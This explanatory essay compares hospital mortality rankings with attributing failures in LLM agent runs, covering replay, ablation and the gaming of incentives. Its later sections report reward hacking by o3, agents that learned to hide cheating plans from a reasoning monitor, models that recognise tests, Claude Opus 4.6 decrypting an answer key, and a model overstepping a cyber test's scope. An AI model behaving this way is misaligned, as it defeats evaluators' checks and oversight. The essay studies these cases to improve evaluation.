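After analysts allow for chance and for recorded differences between patients, the remaining variation can reflect quality of care, but it also includes differences in illness that nobody recorded and differences in how hospitals apply definitions. Pitches and colleagues use the term "case-mix adjustment fallacy" for the assumption that this variation must reflect quality of care.

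In *Do inter-hospital comparisons of in-hospital, acute myocardial infarction case-fatality rates*, Aelvoet, Terryn and colleagues (2010) allowed for this doubt when comparing hospitals across 46,287 heart attack admissions in Belgium. They reasoned that unrecorded differences could by themselves produce a relative risk anywhere from about 0.75 to 1.35. They therefore called a hospital's result inconclusive if its death rate was between 25% below and 35% above that of the others, even if the difference was statistically significant. This seems a sensible precaution when comparing agents on different customers' cases.

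In Hofer's model, one hospital in ten gave poor care. Flagging hospitals with high mortality caught only 35% of these, but 52% of the flagged hospitals gave poor care, about five times the overall rate. High mortality is therefore a fair reason to inspect a hospital, but it is weak grounds for punishment because almost half of the flagged hospitals did not give poor care.

Chance variation helps explain the low detection rate. Under Hofer's assumptions about the share of deaths that are preventable, the same patients would suffer about 27% more deaths in a poor-quality hospital. For a single illness with 20 expected deaths a year, that is about five extra deaths, and chance alone typically moves the count by four or five.

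### Which deaths count, and for whom

Hospital rankings also depend on how analysts count deaths. Kristoffersen, Helgeland and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing hospital mortality*, studied Norwegian patients with heart attacks, strokes and broken hips. Their preferred measure counts deaths within 30 days of admission, wherever they occur, and divides each transferred patient among hospitals in proportion to the days spent in each. They classed hospitals as having high, medium or low mortality by this measure, then by two simpler ones. The table gives the share of hospitals whose class changed.

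| | Counting only deaths in hospital | Leaving out transferred patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 18.2% | 14.6% |
| Stroke | 25.4% | 15.3% |
| Hip fracture | 27.6% | 36.2% |

One hospital's stroke mortality was low by the preferred measure but high when the researchers left out transferred patients. Hip fracture mortality is especially sensitive to whether deaths outside hospital are counted, because 51% of the deaths within 30 days happened there. A hospital that sends patients home early will have fewer deaths on its own wards, whatever happens to those patients afterwards.

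Under the preferred measure, a patient who spends 10 days in one hospital and 15 in the next counts as 0.4 of a patient for the first and 0.6 for the second. This avoids counting patients twice, but days are a poor measure of influence. A doctor who misses a stroke in the first hour may affect the outcome more than three weeks of good care elsewhere.

Assigning patients to individual doctors is even harder. Suppose a ward doctor admits 100 patients. Eighty stay on the ward, where 2 die. The other 20 get worse and move to a colleague in intensive care, where 6 die.

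| Rule for assigning patients | Ward doctor's mortality | Intensive care doctor's mortality |
|---|---|---|
| To the doctor who admitted them | 8 of 100 (8%) | No patients |
| To the last doctor who treated them | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The treatment is the same in both rows. If the ward doctor was slow to notice that some patients were getting worse, the last-doctor rule even helps her, because their deaths count against her colleague.

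Report cards on single doctors also suffer from small numbers. Their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between doctors, is

reliability = *V*ᵈ ÷ (*V*ᵈ + *V*ᵖ/*n*)

where *V*ᵈ is the variance between doctors, *V*ᵖ the variance between one doctor's patients, and *n* the number of patients each doctor has. Suppose doctors account for 4% of the total variance. With 20 patients each, reliability is 0.45, so more than half of the variation in the scores is noise. A reliability of 0.8 takes 96 patients with the same condition, which many doctors never have.

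Khoo and colleagues recommend more measurement of individual doctors in general hospital medicine, but several of the studies they review instead compare large groups, such as temporary and permanent doctors. Group comparisons are more reliable because they average over many patients and doctors, but they can't identify which doctor to retrain.

### Reading a run for the decisive error

Agent developers usually start by reading the trajectory of a failed run to find the step that went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally define this step. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′ be the same run with one mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0. When several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

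That choice is a convention. Suppose the booking agent misreads a test result, grades an urgent referral as routine and books a late slot. Correcting any one of these steps might have got the patient seen in time, but by convention the failure is attributed to the misreading because it came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. In the example, that could be days later, when somebody else takes the last early slot. A developer fixing the agent needs to find the earliest mistake, but a hospital deciding when a supervisor should step in needs to know when it becomes too late to prevent the failure.

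Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. When GPT-4o read the logs, the best method for each task identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, accuracy for steps fell to nearly zero. Totals across failures were more useful than individual verdicts, since in one hand-built system every method correctly identified the agent that had caused the most failures.

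Another early study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), sorts failures into 14 kinds, in a taxonomy called MAST. Six expert annotators examined seven frameworks for building teams of agents, on more than 200 tasks. Redesigning the systems while keeping the same model improved success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another, so at least some of the causes lay outside the model.

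MAST's labels describe a run but don't establish what caused its result. Failures to verify work, for instance, also appear often in successful runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. This seems right, and the same objection applies to comparisons of hospital records. Reading transcripts is still a good way to find out what to test. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find about 81% of the labels, and 500 were enough for 95%.

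### Newer benchmarks and their shortcuts

Newer datasets are much larger, partly because researchers create failures by inserting an error into a run, so they know which step is wrong without asking an expert. Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels made this way. AFTraj mixes inserted errors with natural ones, and the task in Aegis is to identify every agent at fault.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 on these datasets with simple methods that cannot check one step against another. On Who&When Pro and AFTraj, the simple method was a word-counting classifier that processes each step separately. On Aegis, it was a rule that labels every agent as at fault.

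| Test | GPT-4.1 | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, one text-game agent: right step | 58.8% | 100% |
| AFTraj: right step | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Aegis: partial credit for overlapping sets | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| Aegis: exactly the right set | 20.7% | 1.5% |

The classifier's perfect score comes from traces left by inserting the errors. In the text game, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs, so choosing the last step with any reasoning almost always identified the error. Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. On AFTraj's natural failures, the classifier found 20% of the errors and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%.

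Xu and Gao also tested other models without extra training, including Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 57.2% on the text game, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 60.7% on AFTraj. Prompted models now find the right step in roughly 50–60% of cases on these two tests. That is far above 14.2%, but the 14.2% was measured on different runs, and the comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

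A still simpler shortcut is to always blame the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that this rule was right 67–96% of the time on the benchmarks it examined. In the paper's own set of 596 failed customer-service runs, only 66 (11%) contained a step that made success impossible. In most of the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have finished. By convention, these failures are labeled at the point where the agent stopped, usually near the end. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

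### Replaying a run with one step changed

An evaluator who can reset a sandbox can test a suspected cause directly by restoring the agent and its environment to the moment before the suspected step, changing that step, and letting the agent continue. Both versions use the same case, so the evaluator doesn't need to adjust for differences between cases.

Restarting a run can change its result even without a correction, because the agent may do better on a second try. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) therefore add a placebo. They restore the run, repeat the agent's original action, and let the agent continue from there five times. They then do the same with the corrected action. Their causal repair score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the placebo.

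In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Several models proposed a better email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five after the original email, so the causal repair was 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five with the original refund. Someone reading only the failed log could not have known that the agent often recovered from step 42.

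Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score of the 13 models tested on 62 failures, at 51.3 points (confidence interval 40 to 63). No two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and five failures were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with other models about which step went wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing runs, so agreement about the step is a weak guide to whether a correction works. The agent repeated each of the 62 failures on most fresh attempts, so the scores may not apply to occasional failures.

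A successful repair doesn't have to undo the original mistake either. Some of the tasks involved photographs and handwriting, and two models that can't process images did about as well on these as the other models. Often it was enough to make the agent open a picture it had ignored.

Replay also requires a complete copy of the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. The restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem, because copies restored from the same save always agreed. The save left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decides which tool calls fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 matched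 the original run.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals. When they also reset the random numbers before every step, 68 matched. Most of this gap came from harmless text about when logins expire. When they compared only the databases and verdicts, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the added resets. But reconstructions with matching databases can still behave differently later. In one such pair, the agent had logged in 20 times. One reconstruction had issued a new login token each time, and the other had reissued the same one. After a logout, the first token could still edit a playlist in one reconstruction but not in the other.

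The evaluator also has to decide whether to undo a mistake in the agent's memory, in the outside world, or in both. If the booking agent has given away another patient's slot, deleting the error from its history leaves the slot taken. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from correct code, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work. Correcting only the agents' memory would not have removed that disadvantage.

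### Dividing credit between a model and a harness

Changing one step explains the outcome of only a single run. To find out how much a whole part contributes, developers often use ablation, where they remove the part or replace it with an older version and measure the change. For example, a hospital could use a crossed design to test its booking agent, running all four combinations of old and new model with old and new harness.

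| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 55% |
| New model | 60% | 80% |

The full upgrade raises the score from 50 to 80, a gain of 30 points. Adding only the new model to the old system raises the score by 10 points, and adding only the new harness raises it by 5, for a total of 15, or half the gain. Restoring only the old model in the upgraded system lowers the score by 25 points, and restoring only the old harness lowers it by 20, for a total of 45. The totals differ because the new parts work better together. This interaction adds 80 − 60 − 55 + 50 = 15 points.

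The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the gain by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could arrive:

- Model: 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, an average of 17.5.
- Harness: 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 12.5.

The two values add up to 30, unlike those from either of the simpler methods. Each includes 7.5 points, half of the interaction. But the 15 points arise only from the combination, and the equal split comes from a rule for fair division, so it doesn't show which part caused them. The interaction itself is more useful to an engineer, because even the ranking of models can change when the harness changes.

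When deciding what to change, the hospital should compare the options it has. If it already has the new harness, switching to the new model adds 25 points, whatever the model's Shapley value. The Shapley values would also change if the starting system or the mix of referrals were different.

Crossed designs need a lot of data. With 100 independent runs in each of the four combinations, the interaction of 15 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 34. Running the same referrals through every combination usually narrows the interval. Each added part with two versions doubles the number of combinations, so five such parts make 32. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies Shapley values to the steps of a run, which can interact just as parts can, but it tested the method on artificial examples with known answers.

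Ablation by itself can also make a useful part look worthless. If two clerks check every booking and either would catch nearly all the errors, removing one changes almost nothing. An evaluator who removed each clerk in turn might wrongly conclude that the hospital needs neither.

### Cause, fault and responsibility

Suppose a referral has two pages, and the vendor's harness cuts off the second, which contains an alarming test result. The model grades the referral as routine. The hospital allows clerks 15 seconds per booking, and a clerk approves the grade. The patient starts treatment too late.

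Several things caused the delay, in the sense that changing any one of them could have prevented it. The harness could have passed on both pages, the clerk could have had time to open the referral, or the doctor could have put the result on the first page. Replay can test some of these claims, but it can't determine fault, which depends on whether somebody fell short of a standard they should have met. The model's grade may have been reasonable for the page it received. The vendor was at fault if it had promised to handle long referrals, and the hospital was at fault if it knew that nobody can check a booking in 15 seconds. The doctor probably did nothing wrong, because nobody had mentioned a limit.

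Fault and harm also don't always occur together. MontyCloud's security agent skipped its checks and nothing broke, while some patients die despite excellent care. Users can contribute to a bad result without being at fault, as when participants in the chatbot study left out symptoms they could not have known were important. When agents act for different people, the standard for judging fault may also be in dispute. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the same act can be faithful to one agent's client and a failure for another's. A clinic's agent that keeps the last appointment for emergencies serves the clinic but disappoints the patient whose agent requested it.

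Responsibility is a separate question about who must explain what happened, repair it and perhaps pay for it. It depends on law, contracts and who could have prevented the harm. Often only the developer can change the model. The hospital, as the deployer, chooses the agent's permissions and the clerks' workload, and a user may control only what goes into the referral. A Shapley value measures how much success rates changed, not what anybody owed the patient, so a value of 17.5 out of 30 doesn't make a developer 58% responsible.

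### What cannot be replayed

A model that runs on another company's servers may not give the same output when a run is replayed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept repeated runs as a substitute for exact replay, provided that the evaluator shows that restored runs behave like the original on average. Showing this takes many continuations, because with five per version, as in *ReplayRCA*, a success rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

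The problem is harder when people are involved. If the corrected agent asks a patient a new question, the recording contains no answer. A simulated patient can supply one, but real patients may behave differently. A clerk who has learned that the first booking was wrong can't check it again without being influenced by that knowledge. Other conditions change too, as other patients take slots and doctors change their schedules.

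To measure effects on people, the hospital has to randomize new patients between versions of the agent. That gives the average effect of a change but not the cause of one patient's delay. For a single case, the hospital can combine replays with data on similar patients. Suppose it replays the agent with both pages of the referral, and the agent books an urgent slot in 19 of 20 runs. If 80% of similar patients attend urgent appointments, this patient would have had about a 76% chance (0.95 × 0.80) of a timely visit, so the missing page probably caused the delay. The replay supports the 95% well, but the 80% comes from other patients, so the hospital has to check again that they were similar to this one.

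## What happens when scores carry rewards or penalties

If the hospital pays its vendor a bonus whenever the booking agent's score rises, the vendor can earn the bonus by improving the agent, but there may be cheaper ways to raise the score.

A vendor can raise a process measure by making the agent perform the counted act when it is useless, or by recording the act without performing it. If the contract rewards looking up the scan result before setting the urgency, an agent can open every result and ignore it. An outcome may be hard to fake, especially a death, but the score also depends on which cases are counted and how much risk their records show. A hospital can turn away patients who are likely to do badly, or record more of its patients' illnesses so that risk adjustment predicts more deaths.

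American hospitals have faced such incentives for more than thirty years. Researchers have found signs of all these responses, but some apparent gaming had another cause.

### Antibiotics within four hours

In 2003, American guidelines recommended that patients with pneumonia get antibiotics within four hours of reaching hospital. Insurers tied payments to this measure, and hospitals' scores became public. But to meet the deadline, doctors had to give antibiotics before they could be sure who had pneumonia.

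*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in the first half of 2003 with those admitted in the first half of 2005.

| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 199 | 319 |
| Antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
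| No abnormality on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Pneumonia as the final diagnosis | 75.9% | 58.9% |

The process score rose by 12 points. But the number of patients admitted for pneumonia who turned out not to have it rose from about 48 to 131, and the average patient received more antibiotics. Mortality did not change significantly, though 518 patients are far too few to show a small change.

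Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, compared 548 patients before and after the time limit for the first antibiotic dose fell from eight hours to four. Under the shorter limit, the odds that a patient met the criteria for pneumonia at admission were 39% lower. The average time to the first dose fell only from 167 minutes to 158. O'Reilly (2008) reported that doctors were 39% more likely to misdiagnose, which confuses odds with probability. The share of discharge diagnoses that didn't fit the criteria rose by about a fifth, from 38.0% to 46.1%.

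Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the rule. In a national sample of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms, the rate of pneumonia diagnosis was about the same before and after public reporting, at 10% and 11%. If false diagnoses had grown everywhere as they did in Kanwar and colleagues' study, and the number of true cases had stayed the same, the rate would have reached about 13%. So the increase in false diagnoses was probably smaller nationally, or confined to some hospitals.

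The rule's designers later extended the limit to six hours. In *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008), Wachter and colleagues draw the general lesson that results from patients with a known diagnosis may not hold for patients who don't have one yet. They also suggest that for some measures a band of acceptable performance makes more sense than a target of 100%, so that a doctor who is unsure can wait for the X-ray without failing the measure.

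### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The rates were adjusted for risk, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things the database does not contain.

In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* cites another survey in which 66% of New York surgeons said they would be less willing to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, for which nobody published results.

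In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for the effect in Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They measured illness by how much hospital care a patient had needed in the previous year. They compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can choose, with heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily avoid because they arrive as emergencies.

| Change in previous year's hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | Three neighbouring states | All other states |
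|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, while bypass patients became healthier mainly in the two states with report cards. Heart attack patients in those states became more likely to have a bypass, but only if they had not been in hospital the year before. Among the sicker heart attack patients, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose about 2 percentage points from 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run, although sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals.

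Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If New York's surgeons had been refusing risky patients, more patients should have gone to other states for surgery. Instead, the share of older New Yorkers who had their bypass out of state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, even though New York's patients were becoming riskier by the study's measures.

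In both studies, bypass surgery after a heart attack became more common. The studies cover different periods, and Peterson and colleagues' data end in 1992, the year New York first named surgeons. Their mortality figures also include only patients who had the operation, so they can't show what happened to patients who were refused it.

However, refusals alone can't easily explain the harm that Dranove and colleagues report. The sicker patients' chance of a bypass stayed about the same, while their chance of angioplasty (widening the artery with a balloon) fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points. Even if every patient who lost an angioplasty had come back with heart failure, that would not explain the whole 2-point rise. Slower treatment or something else that happened in those two states may also have contributed. There is fairly good evidence that surgeons selected patients, but weaker evidence on how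 many patients this harmed.

Report cards can also improve results without anyone gaming them. MDedge summarises a study of New York data from 1989 to 2002 in which surgeons with poor grades were more likely to retire or stop practising. The reports did not shift patients towards the better hospitals.

### Penalties for readmission

Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, created in 2010, cuts payments to hospitals where unusually many patients return within 30 days. Penalties began in October 2012 and first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty was initially 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments and later rose to 3%.

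Recorded readmissions fell, but much of the fall came from changes in how hospital stays were recorded. A growing number of patients had "observation stays", in which they occupy a hospital bed but count as outpatients, so the readmission measure leaves them out. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) examined 8.9 million hospitalisations. Readmissions for the three conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points under the official definition, but by 0.66 points with observation stays included, which was no more than the fall for conditions that carried no penalty.

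Several of the same researchers found that this was mostly not gaming. Their paper, *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023), shows that observation stays grew almost as fast for conditions without penalties. Reclassifying a patient can cost a hospital more than 75% of the payment for that stay, while the average annual penalty in 2018 was $217,000. Hospitals had more reason to fear Medicare's auditors, who were looking for short admissions that should have been billed as observation. In 2013 those audits identified $3.65 billion in overpayments, seven times the readmission penalties of 2022.

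A change to the claim form had a similar effect. In 2011, the number of diagnoses a hospital could list rose from nine or ten to 25. Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, found that the number of kinds of illness recorded per patient jumped by 18% on 1 January 2011. With more illnesses recorded, risk adjustment made the same number of readmissions look better, even though patients had not suddenly become sicker. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses and found that the post-2010 acceleration in the decline of readmissions shrank by 48%.

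Some hospitals may still have changed whom they readmitted. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) studied patients who returned to an emergency department after a hospital stay. The programme was associated with 1.4% fewer readmissions among these patients, and 1.2% fewer for conditions that usually require admission.

If hospitals sent home patients who needed to be admitted, deaths should have risen. Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018) studied 115,245 heart failure patients in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4% while deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, according to OR Manager, a trade publication. Deaths might have risen anyway, so two larger studies compared the rise with the earlier trend.

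Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, divided ten years and 8.3 million hospitalisations into four periods. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, before the programme was announced, and by 0.49 points from the second period to the third, after the announcement. The difference of 0.22 points is about one extra death per 450 discharges. The death rate for pneumonia also rose faster after the announcement, but the rate for heart attacks did not.

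*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) used monthly data and found no significant change in the mortality trend for any of the three conditions. Heart failure deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007.

These results are closer than they seem. Khera and colleagues estimate that heart failure deaths rose by 0.004 points a month before the announcement and 0.010 points a month after it. Averaged over 30-month periods like those in the other study, the faster rise amounts to an extra 0.09 points, with a 95% range from −0.03 to about 0.23. That range just includes Wadhera and colleagues' figure of 0.22.

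Two further findings weaken the case that the penalties caused deaths. Wadhera and colleagues saw no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of *admission*, so some patients who would have died in the hospital may instead have died in the weeks after discharge. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reports that heart failure readmissions fell twice as much among Black patients as among white patients in the same hospitals, yet mortality rose only among white patients. The penalties probably did not cause many deaths, but a small increase remains possible.

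### Agents that pass without doing the task

Developers train models by rewarding high scores, so training can favour whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it. As a result, an agent can exploit a weak check even without being offered a bonus.

Some checks pass an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular benchmarks, including τ-bench. In τ-bench's simulated airline, some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, so the correct response leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. For these requests, the benchmark should check both the final database and whether the agent told the customer why it had refused.

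Faulty tests can also reward memorization. In early 2026, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that its models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests require details missing from the task description, such as a function name. A model that saw the original fix in training can supply these details, while a more capable model that hasn't seen it would fail.

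Other models exploit the scoring itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program faster. Instead, o3 found the answer the grader had already calculated and returned it. METR caught o3 cheating in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research tasks but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on another. METR thinks o3 cheated more on the first set because it could read the whole scoring program there.

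Scoring the steps as well doesn't necessarily help if the developer also trains on that score. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used a second model to read a coding agent's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat. The monitor worked well when they used it only to observe the agent. When they penalised the agent in training for flagged reasoning, it eventually learned to cheat without writing the plan down. The process score improved although the agent still cheated, and the researchers lost their best means of detecting the cheating.

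### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges.

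Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report published with the model, states that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with such suspicions, misbehaviour increased in some tests, so part of the model's good behaviour in testing seems to have depended on recognising the test.

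Recognizing an evaluation can also help a model get the answer. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, working on a web-research benchmark of 1,266 questions, twice guessed that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. Two cases hardly affect the score, but they show that light encryption no longer keeps a published answer key secret.

### The cases a vendor leaves out

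Companies that sell agents can select cases much as surgeons did. Suppose a hospital sends the booking agent 1,000 referrals, and the agent correctly books 95% of the 700 simple ones and 60% of the 300 complicated ones, or 84.5% overall. If the vendor changes the agent to pass every complicated referral to a clerk, and reports accuracy only on the cases the agent accepted, the reported accuracy rises to 95%.

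This may be good for patients. If the clerks get 80% of the complicated referrals right, the hospital's overall accuracy rises to 90.5%. But if the extra work overwhelms them and they get only 50% right, it falls to 81.5%, below where it started, even though the vendor reports 95% in both cases.

The hospital can prevent this by counting every referral it sends the agent in the denominator, as Dranove and colleagues did when they followed all heart attack patients, not only those who had surgery. It should also report the share of referrals that the agent hands over, since an agent that accepts only the ten easiest referrals a day could score perfectly.

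### Which level is harder to game

How easily a measure can be gamed depends mainly on who chooses the cases and who keeps the record. An outcome measure is hard to game when the scored party controls neither. The death rate among heart attack patients is a fairly good example, because the patients arrive as emergencies and the deaths appear in public records. The death rate after planned surgery is easier to game because the surgeon chooses the patients. A process measure is hard to game when somebody else logs the act and the act is of little use unless done properly. A hospital's calendar log is better evidence that an agent made a booking than the vendor's summary, but neither shows that the agent considered how urgent the case was.

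In a sandbox, the evaluator chooses the tasks, so an agent can't pick easy ones. But in an end-to-end sandbox test, the agent can run commands and may be able to reach the files that decide its score. A component test that stops after one proposal gives the model no such access, but the model can more easily learn the test's fixed answers in training. When agents are evaluated in real use, it is less of a problem that they might recognize a test, but the vendor has more room to select cases.

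Incentives also depend on whether the parts of a system are scored separately or together. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, points out that a hospital can improve its score by giving risky patients to its best surgeons, while a surgeon with a personal score has a reason to avoid those patients. By the same reasoning, scoring the agent and the clerks together gives the vendor less reason to push difficult cases onto the clerks, but makes it harder to tell which of them needs to improve.

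### Remedies

Hidden tests make answers harder to memorise, and evaluators can replace any tests that leak. Hiding the tests would not have stopped the do-nothing agent from passing tasks on τ-bench, because the fault was in how the benchmark checked results. It also doesn't prevent a model from noticing that a task looks artificial, and it makes faults harder for outsiders to find. Evaluators should therefore try to cheat on their own tests before using them, starting with an agent that does nothing.

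Pairing two measures works when gaming either one makes the other worse. Antibiotic timing needs to be paired with a measure such as the share of treated patients who had pneumonia. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* applied such a measure in 48 Michigan hospitals and found that 12.0% of 17,290 treated patients did not meet the criteria for pneumonia. In Kanwar and colleagues' data, this pairing would have shown the problem at once. Deaths are the obvious measure to pair with readmissions, but 8 million hospitalisations were not enough to settle whether deaths had risen. A booking agent's speed is easier to pair with its rate of wrong urgency grades, because those errors are common enough to count.

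Audits of records catch cheating that isn't visible in the score, but the rarer the cheating is, the more runs an auditor has to read. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an auditor who reads random runs needs about 9 if the agent cheats in 30% of them, and about 400 if it cheats in 0.7%. This assumes that the auditor recognises cheating in every run that contains it. Auditors also have to consider innocent explanations, as in the example of the longer claim forms.

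A hospital can also collect a measure without rewarding it. Publishing the measure may still create an incentive, because surgeons feared a bad report card even where no payment depended on it. Keeping the measure private, and out of both contracts and training, protects it better. Baker and colleagues recommend something similar for a model's written reasoning, which developers should monitor but not train against directly. But a developer who sees a problem in the reasoning then has to fix it some other way, and will be tempted to use the measure for training after all.

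## Safety evaluations of agents

Serious harm from an agent is rare, and evaluators don't want to cause it just to measure it. They therefore rely largely on indirect evidence, whereas a hospital can count fairly common errors, such as its booking agent's wrong urgency grades. The same test result can be good evidence on one question but almost worthless on another.

### Four questions about safety

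An evaluator may want to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, whether the safeguards around it work, or how often harm occurs. The table applies these questions to the risk that the booking agent opens patient records it has no permission to read.

| Question | In the booking example | Level of test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Could the model find a way into the records? | The model in the best available harness, with safeguards off |
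| Propensity | Does it try when this would finish the task sooner? | The model in realistic situations where it has a choice |
| Safeguards | Does the permission check stop it, and does anyone notice? | The complete agent, or one safeguard, under deliberate attack |
| Harm | How many patients have their records exposed? | The deployed system, with its staff and users |

Capability tests can easily understate what a model can do. For example, an evaluator who tested Kimi K2.7 on office tasks only in the Codex CLI harness would have badly underestimated it. A model's propensity to misbehave depends even more on the situation. The main model in Vaid's experiments cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use.

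In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

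That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. The figure describes the model's propensity on one kind of task, with an open internet connection and no cyber safeguards. It doesn't estimate how often customers' agents attack strangers, because few customers set such tasks and the released products have safeguards. A low rate among customers also wouldn't show that the model is unlikely to attack strangers when it has the opportunity.

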